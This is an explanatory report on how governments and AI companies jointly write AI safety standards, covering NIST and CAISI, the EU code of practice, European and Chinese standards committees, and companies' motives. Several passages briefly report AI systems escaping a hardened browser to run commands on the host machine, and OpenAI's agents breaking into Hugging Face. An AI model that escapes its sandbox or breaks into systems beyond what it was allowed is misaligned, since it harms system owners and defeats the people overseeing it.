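# Public-Private Partnership in AI Safety Standard-Setting: Startups, Venture Investors and Cloud Providers

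## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

In a public-private partnership on AI safety standards, governments and companies work out together how developers should test AI systems and keep them within safe limits. Governments contribute legal authority and buying power, while companies contribute engineers, models and often the first draft of the standard. Other industries have long worked this way, and US policy has for decades directed federal agencies to look for a privately written standard before writing their own. AI is a harder case because the companies best able to write a test for the most capable models are the same companies the test would constrain.

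A standard is a written specification of what a product or process must do, or of how to test it. A standard is not binding in itself. The European Union's consolidated regulation on standardisation (2024) defines it as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A law binds everyone it covers, and courts enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no regulator can enforce as such. Six AI companies made one in December 2026 when they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company's safety policy is an internal rule that the company writes, applies to itself and can change. "Guardrail" is a loose term for any of these, and for technical safeguards.

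### One test, from company rule to condition of sale

A test of whether an AI model can carry out dangerous cyberattacks begins inside a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous ability stays unreleased until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

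OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's first model to cross that threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient.

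So the internal rule had some practical effect, but OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the results. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, though they still choose the thresholds.

Under a published standard, a single company would no longer make those choices alone. The closest thing so far is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an association of frontier developers. It describes a consensus among members on two warning signs: a model that gives real help ("uplift") to attackers with little expertise, and a model that can run a whole attack by itself. The members' wording still differs a good deal. Amazon's threshold concerns help to a moderately skilled attacker, someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber work.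 One of Meta's concerns a model's ability to break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift and little agreement on what counts as good security in the target.

A real standard would have to specify those points, as well as which tasks and tools to use, how many attempts to allow, whether the safeguards are on, and who marks the answers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has started work on testing methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft guide to testing language models, and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on another draft, about measuring uplift. Deciding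 how much uplift is too much is a separate and less technical question.

The test would become a condition of sale if a law barred companies from selling models that had not passed it. The EU has part of such a law. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it contains no cyber test with a pass mark, which a standard could supply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for these models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

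### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law refers to it. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, a company that follows one enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start from the position that it has met the matching legal duty. Companies may comply some other way, but few will want to, because they would then have to make the case themselves. According to the European Parliament briefing, the code of practice gives no such presumption. In the James Elliott case, discussed in ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice went further and treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that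 private organisations are producing texts with clear legal effects.

In the United States, the governing circular from the White House budget office (OMB, 2016) directs agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of their own in regulation and purchasing, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that departs from the rule has to report why. To qualify, a standard must come from an open and balanced process in which no single interest dominates, with due process, a right of appeal, and general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. Agencies should also weigh whether small firms can comply and whether fees keep them out of the drafting. Where possible, agencies should prefer a performance standard, which specifies the result but not the method. For the cyber test, such a standard would require that attackers cannot get a working exploit out of the model and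 let each company decide how to stop them.

The Forum's cyber report would probably fail the OMB test, since it grew out of discussions among member firms. But the circular lets an agency use a standard from elsewhere when no suitable consensus standard exists, and few exist in AI safety. An industry document could therefore end up in a federal rule or contract without going through the open process that the policy favours.

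If a federal buyer accepts only AI models that have passed a given test, a company that wants the business will run that test, without any new legislation. NIST reports that its office for testing AI models has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support evaluation at the purchasing stage.

Private parties can do the same. A bank that licenses a model can write the cyber test into the contract, so that failing the test is a breach of contract. If a developer skips the test, an insurer can charge it more or refuse coverage. Most of these contracts and policies are confidential, so it is hard to tell how common such terms are in AI.

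Standards can also gain legal weight through the courts. In a negligence case, the question is whether the company took reasonable care, and a court can measure the company's conduct against a published standard. Following the standard helps the company's defense but does not guarantee that it will win. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though carrying them was not yet customary in the trade. An industry therefore cannot lower its legal duty simply by agreeing on a weak standard.

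### The bodies that write them

NIST publishes guidance, coordinates the government's work on AI standards and takes part in outside standards bodies, but it has no power to regulate AI companies. Its AI testing office opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The office has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains the new name and the office's duties. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. CAISI is still the name in common use and appears on most of the office's agreements and test reports. The office helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also has orders to guard against "burdensome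 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same staff test the industry's products and defend its interests abroad.

In Europe, AI safety standards are written by CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations that usually work together. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) describes European standardisation as organised "by and for the stakeholders concerned", who take part in these two bodies through national delegations. In May 2023, the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The European Parliament briefing lists the delay among the reasons lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

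The Commission now wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still longer than the time since the Commission first asked for AI standards. Frontier labs replace their models within months, so informal industry documents, which are quicker to produce, have a large head start. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also pressed the Commission for more openness in how standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

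The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards jointly. Their members are national bodies. Their standards carry extra weight because, as the OMB circular explains, World Trade Organization rules require the United States to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

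The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is an industry association with no public mandate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its reports are not binding, even on its members. None of these organisations can punish a lab for failing a safety test. A proposed industry-funded regulator, modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, would have that power.

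### Four kinds of company

Frontier labs are the most visible companies in debates over AI safety standards, but three other kinds have a stake. Startups are young, investor-funded companies, most of which build products on models that others have trained. Venture investors buy shares in many startups and earn most of their return from the few that grow very large. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out large amounts of computing power.

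The categories overlap most among the largest companies. Google trains frontier models and runs a cloud business. Microsoft and Amazon are best known in this field for investing in labs that rent their computing power, but both also develop models and have published their own cyber thresholds.

| Company | Trains frontier models | Rents out computing | Has invested in another frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
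| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Mainly customers | No |
| Typical AI startup | No | No | No |
| Venture investor | No | No | Sometimes |

A cloud provider's view of a safety rule therefore seldom reflects only its interests as a cloud provider. When Amazon comments on a rule for frontier models, it is also a developer of models and an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as a company that rents computing to other developers. All three large cloud providers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and help set its shared thresholds. The typical startup does neither, although it may have to comply with requirements that develop from those thresholds.

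### Why governments need companies at all

AI labs help write safety standards partly because they employ most of the people who know how to get a model to reveal its full hacking ability. Even so, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Access is harder to replace. CAISI could assess the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without an agreement with their makers because both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. No outsider can do that with an unreleased American model, so the government has to ask the developer for access. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. The tester may also need a version with the safeguards off. Astra's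 published exploit results, for example, came from a configuration that ordinary customers do not get.

Repeated tests on long tasks also require a lot of computing. According to the US government plan, large-scale computing often requires long contracts with the biggest cloud providers, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. Under the plan, the government would work with technology companies to widen researchers' access.

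Some of the dependence is a choice, though, because a government can pay for its own testers and computing. In its legislative framework for AI, the White House (2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards". It also called for national security agencies to build up their own technical understanding of frontier models, partly by consulting the developers.

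### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- July 2023: Four developers found the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: The US government announces its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Amazon and Meta join the Frontier Model Forum.
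- July 2024: The EU publishes the AI Act.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let the AI Safety Institute test their models.
- March 2025: The Frontier Model Forum announces an agreement among members to share information on threats.
- June 2025: The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- July 2025: The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models appears.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
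- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts its frontier AI law, SB 53.
- February 2026: The Frontier Model Forum publishes its report on cyber thresholds.
- February 2026: CAISI starts a programme on standards for AI agents, as ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) records.
- March 2026: The White House sends Congress its legislative framework.
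- May 2026: CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- May 2026: EU lawmakers amend the AI Act and postpone its high-risk rules.
- August 2026: Most of the AI Act's remaining rules take effect, and enforcement begins.
- September 2026: OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity.
- September 2026: The White House issues an executive order and an industry accord, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).
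- October 2026: The first harmonised standard under the AI Act appears.
- October 2026: The Commission proposes faster standard-setting.
- November 2026: The European Ombudsman calls for more openness in the writing of AI standards.
- December 2026: Six companies agree to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

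## How governments consult companies on standards

The ways governments consult companies on AI standards differ mainly in who drafts the text. An agency can write it and invite comments, or leave the drafting to a committee made up partly of company employees. The table lists the main American and European cases, roughly from the least company control to the most.

| Channel and case | Who may take part | Who writes the text | What the public sees | Legal effect |
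|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments: NIST's risk framework, 2021–23 | Anyone | NIST | Drafts, comments and final text | Voluntary |
| Expert consortium: AI Safety Institute Consortium, from 2024 | Organisations that sign an agreement with NIST | NIST | Draft and final guidance | Voluntary |
| Testing agreement: CAISI and five developers, from 2024 | The developer and the government | Both, by negotiation | Announcements and some results | No power to block a release |
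| Advisory board: Homeland Security, 2024 | People the secretary picks | The department and the board | Final text | Voluntary |
| Joint drafting: White House review framework, 2026 | Developers the White House invites | Officials, with edits from labs | No text as of September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Joint drafting: EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Approved organisations, with extra meetings for model providers | Independent chairs | Drafts and final text | A recognised way to show compliance |
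| Joint drafting: EU harmonised standards, from 2023 | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Those experts | Drafts for comment; final text usually for sale | Presumption of conformity once listed |

### Written comments

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework under a law that Congress passed at the start of 2021. The framework is a general guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system, and it sets no thresholds that a system must meet. NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, and released full drafts in March and August 2022. It also held three workshops and received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations before publishing the final version in January 2023.

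Anyone could comment on drafts of the framework, NIST posted the comments it received, and its staff decided what to change. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's requests with the next draft. The framework is voluntary, but it has begun to have some legal effect. Under a 2025 Texas law, for example, a company that discovers its own violation can use substantial compliance with NIST's companion guide on generative AI as part of its defense.

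The open process did not protect the text afterwards. In its 2025 action plan, the US government told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction came from the White House, not from a new round of comments on the framework. A consultation on the plan had drawn more than 10,000 comments, according to a hearing charter from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). With that many submissions, officials can find support for almost any choice, so the number of comments is weak evidence of who had influence.

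### An expert consortium

In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, including the frontier labs, the large cloud providers, universities and civil society groups. To join, an organisation had to describe the expertise it could offer and then sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST. Members worked in five groups on subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and labelling AI-generated content.

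NIST still wrote the guidance and released drafts for public comment. Members could discuss it earlier and in more detail with the staff writing it, in conversations the public could not follow. Members had no vote, and joining did not oblige them to adopt anything.

They also had little say over the consortium's purpose, which changed under the new administration. Wired reported that in March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills NIST wanted and added work on reducing "ideological bias". By July 2025 "safety" had gone from the name as well. The action plan calls it the NIST AI Consortium and gives it the task of developing new ways to measure AI. The plan also has NIST convene companies, academics and public bodies to develop national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture.

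### Testing agreements

Since 2024, five developers have each signed a private testing agreement with the government. A company decides whether to sign and what to hand over, and CAISI runs its own tests. CAISI can tell a company that a model looks dangerous, but it has no authority to stop the release.

These agreements can still change a product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a known weakness could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The government supplied the expertise in this case, which shows that officials do not always depend on the labs for it.

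Such agreements shape standards indirectly, because methods that CAISI develops on a lab's models can end up in NIST's guidance. The public has seen announcements and some results, but not the full terms. In May 2026, CNN (2026) reported that an announcement of three new deals, made earlier that month, was no longer on the Commerce Department's website.

CAISI's independence from companies matters less if it isn't also independent of politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, although these Commerce Department testers are supposed to be independent. A lab with good White House connections could now have a second way to reach them, but there is no public evidence that any lab has used it.

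### Advisory boards

On an advisory board, company leaders advise a senior official directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to set up such a board on the safety of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, an airline and an oil producer. The rest came from government, universities and civil society.

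The department created the board under a statute that lets the secretary exempt advisory bodies from the usual federal rules on open meetings. In November 2024 the department published the board's one substantial product, a voluntary framework that divides safety responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. Under the framework, for example, developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, and cloud providers should vet their hardware suppliers. The board's members included the chief executives of several companies the framework addresses.

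The board lasted about nine months. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. No agency had turned the framework into a rule by then.

The Trump administration has since gone back to consulting advisers. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development, and it has promised to engage with frontier developers.

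### Joint drafting in Washington: the order of June 2026

The United States came closest to writing rules with the labs in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model that April because of the model's hacking ability, and the White House began to reconsider its opposition to safety reviews. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, described an early idea for a working group of technology executives and officials that would design the whole oversight process. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans.

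Trump then put off signing a similar order because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had also argued that a longer review period would slow product releases. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a review of up to 30 days.

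The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), splits the work in two. Officials alone develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies then design the review procedure "with AI developers". Under that procedure a developer can:

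- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence. NIST writes most of the government's public guidance on AI testing, but the order gives it only a consulting role in the government's most consequential test.

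The agencies had 60 days. In late July Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reports that the three labs gave feedback before the deadline. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports instead that those labs and Meta had not seen details before a briefing on 4 August. The most likely explanation is that the labs had seen a draft but not the finished text.

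Companies at the August briefing could read the final version of the framework but not scan or photograph it, so attendees were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

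The framework's contents are known only from people who attended. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Open-weight models appear to be outside it. That spares their makers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Critics who usually want opposite things from AI policy both objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime", and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook only companies can read does not work.

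Because the drafts are secret, outsiders also cannot judge how much the labs' edits changed. The final version contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab struck such a process from an earlier draft or officials never included one.

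Companies had reasons to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Forlini recounts that in June the government had effectively taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. A developer that declines the review knows that officials have used a much more drastic measure. Five Democratic senators complained to the administration about this "unpredictable approach", and a published procedure would have partly addressed their complaint.

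### The EU code of practice, step by step

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission's AI Office invited interested parties to apply to take part. It appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair and vice-chair four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The first full meeting took place at the end of September. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments on each. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 May.

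The chairs drafted the code, but the model providers it would cover also had their own workshops with them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a spring 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl, reports that over 1,000 parties expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported workshop invitation list, which implies a little over 30 companies in all.

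The other 350 or so organisations took part through working groups and large plenary meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not speak or use a chat, only react with emojis. The Observatory's sources said that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an article in Tech Policy Press, adds that a few leading US companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

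Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did by headcount, but a few dozen companies that can talk to the drafters directly are in a stronger position than hundreds of organisations that can only respond with emojis. Only the providers could tell the chairs which tests were feasible, which would justify holding the workshops but not keeping the minutes from everyone else.

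The Observatory also looked at the outside contractors that supported the AI Office. The French consultancy Wavestone, which led the group, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were paying members of another contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to insiders, the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments before these reached the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the Observatory consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The Commission and the AI Office did not reply to the Observatory before publication, and Wavestone would not specify its tasks. The investigation does not show that any contractor distorted a summary.

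### What changed between the drafts

Because the chairs published every draft, outsiders can compare what the companies requested with what changed. In confidential papers that the Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The next draft made that change and also softened several copyright duties the companies had objected to, though some of these changes did not last.

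| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that providers must assess | Optional | Off the required list, but providers must look for further systemic risks |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Providers carry out due diligence | Providers make reasonable efforts to get information | No separate measure |
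| Copyright-infringing use of a model | Prohibited | Providers make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output | Providers add safeguards and prohibit it in their terms of use |

The match between request and change is good evidence that lobbying worked, but not proof. The drafters justified the change on discrimination by arguing that developers often cannot know how customers will use a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which reports that reasoning, describes the final version as an attempt to "split the difference". Politics may also have mattered. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that European regulation could kill AI. A formal American complaint about the code became public only in late April, after the third draft, so it cannot explain the changes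 in the table's third column.

Those in charge of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice acknowledged that participants had shaped it. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes", but did not distinguish companies' feedback from everyone else's. When the final code appeared, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said providers had "obtained important concessions" but Parliament had secured provisions on fundamental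 rights and copyright.

Most of the documented weakening was in the provisions on discrimination and copyright. There is much less evidence that companies weakened the provisions on catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A non-profit representative told the Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The final code does require outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anyone who cites the code as a case of capture should therefore specify which chapter they mean.

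More than 20 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer signed.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and a clearer route to compliance, but Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that signing is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied. Non-signatories have to persuade the AI Office of their compliance in some other way, and since August 2026 the office has been able to fine them if they fail. The chairs needed the large developers to join for the code to matter,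 which gave those developers bargaining power until they signed, though Meta's refusal suggests that the chairs did not concede everything.

### The European standards committee

Company employees have the most direct role in Europe's harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies responsible for these standards, gave the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to the committee to write the text. Most of these experts work for employers with an interest in the result. Each draft goes out for public comment through the national bodies, which then vote. A few European groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can join the discussions but cannot vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard before listing it, which gives it legal effect.

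In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 committee members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon. The count does not measure how much each company influenced the wording of the standards. Rules on consensus and national voting limit what one company can do, but a company with subsidiaries in several countries can send an expert through each national body. Drafting can take years of unpaid meetings, which favours employers that can spare the staff.

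The finished standards are also harder to get than the code, which is free online, because national standards bodies usually sell them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may have to release harmonised standards on request, because they are part of EU law and the public has an interest in knowing the law.

Because the drafts were badly behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 that let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts and let a standard skip its final vote if it had passed an earlier one. These measures saved time but reduced the broad participation that is supposed to justify leaving the work to a private committee. The first standard still took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request.

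Because the standards were late, the EU postponed part of the law. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but companies argued that they could not prepare without standards, and the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Lawmakers moved the start to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. There is no good evidence that companies slowed the committee on purpose, but the arrangement creates a poor incentive because the industry that supplies most of the drafters gets more time if they finish late.

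### China's committee

Companies also help write standards in China, but the state controls the result much more tightly. The main body for AI security standards is TC260, a technical committee under the national standards administration and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Large technology companies work on its drafts alongside state research institutes and universities, and the committee publishes drafts of national standards for comment.

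In February 2024 TC260 issued basic security requirements for generative AI services, which became a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company has to register a public chatbot with the regulator before launch, and the regulator uses the requirements to judge the application. The requirements include pass marks, which European and American texts mostly lack. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought not to answer. Many of those questions test for political content that the government forbids. Chinese companies can therefore help with the technical detail, while the government decides the purpose of the tests and whether a product may launch.

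## Why companies seek, accept or resist safety rules

Chinese developers can influence the details of a safety standard but have little room to oppose it, whereas American and European companies can and often do. Yet in 2026 the heads of three frontier labs requested binding rules on their own products. President Trump asked why they would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

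Some of the people at companies who ask for safety rules probably do so out of sincere concern for public safety. A company can also benefit from a safety rule in at least six ways, and the kind of rule it asks for gives some clue to its motive.

| Motive | How a rule helps the company | What the company should do if this is its motive |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable treatment | Officials follow a known procedure, so the company can plan its releases | Support written criteria and deadlines, even fairly strict ones |
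| One national rule | One set of duties replaces those of many states | Ask for a federal law that overrides state laws |
| Protection from liability | Compliance helps the company in court | Ask for immunity in return for compliance |
| Customers' trust | An outside test reassures buyers who cannot judge safety themselves | Want published results or a certificate |
| Relief from a race | Rivals have to take the same precautions | Accept costs, provided close rivals bear them too |
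| Harm to rivals | Weaker rivals cannot afford to comply | Oppose exemptions for smaller firms |

Companies' wish for predictable treatment explains much of what happened in the summer of 2026. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the government restricted some frontier models in June, executives told Politico that these improvised controls did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Companies may also accept a moderate rule now because they expect a harsher one later. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were preparing in October for a Democratic Congress.

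There is less evidence that companies mainly wanted one national rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry was still pushing to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal approach to replace it. A company that asks for this wants fewer rules as well as more uniform ones.

Liability can lead a company to support safety rules or resist them. Following a recognized standard helps its defense if someone sues. But if a lab releases a model after finding a dangerous ability in it and someone gets hurt, the test report becomes evidence against the lab. Companies may therefore support a testing rule that includes legal protection and resist the same rule without it.

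Amodei has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that a marketing campaign cannot fix, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). A credible outside test might help, because most buyers have no way to check a developer's safety claims. Such a test would help careful companies most, so a lab that expects poor results has reason to keep them private.

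A company may resist a safety rule because testing costs money, delays sales and may expose trade secrets. Instead of opposing the rule openly, it can ask for more evidence first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that other industries have used such requests to delay regulation until long after the public needed it, and that AI companies directly influence the research that would supply the evidence. Some of these requests are still reasonable, since a badly designed test can be expensive and detect no problems.

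### The race as a two-firm game

Relief from a race is the least obvious of the six motives, and a simple game illustrates it. Suppose two equally strong labs each decide whether to run a safety test that would delay their next model. The table gives their profits in made-up units, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| **Lab A skips the test** | 10, 5 | 7, 7 |

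If Lab B tests, Lab A earns 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If Lab B skips, Lab A earns 7 by skipping and 5 by testing. Lab A therefore earns 2 more by skipping, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both labs skip and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty above 2 for skipping tests reverses the result. With a penalty of 3, a lab that skips testing while the other lab tests ends up with 7 instead of 10, which is less than the 8 it gets by testing. Both labs therefore test, neither pays the penalty, and both earn more than they did without the rule. The fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 2, so if inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 8.

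Two labs could sometimes keep each other testing without a regulator. If they expect to face the same choice many times, each can threaten to stop testing for good once the other skips. A lab that skips gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round. With these numbers, the threat works if each lab values next round's profit at least two-thirds as much as this round's. It fails if the labs cannot see whether their rival has tested, or if they think the next model could decide which lab wins.

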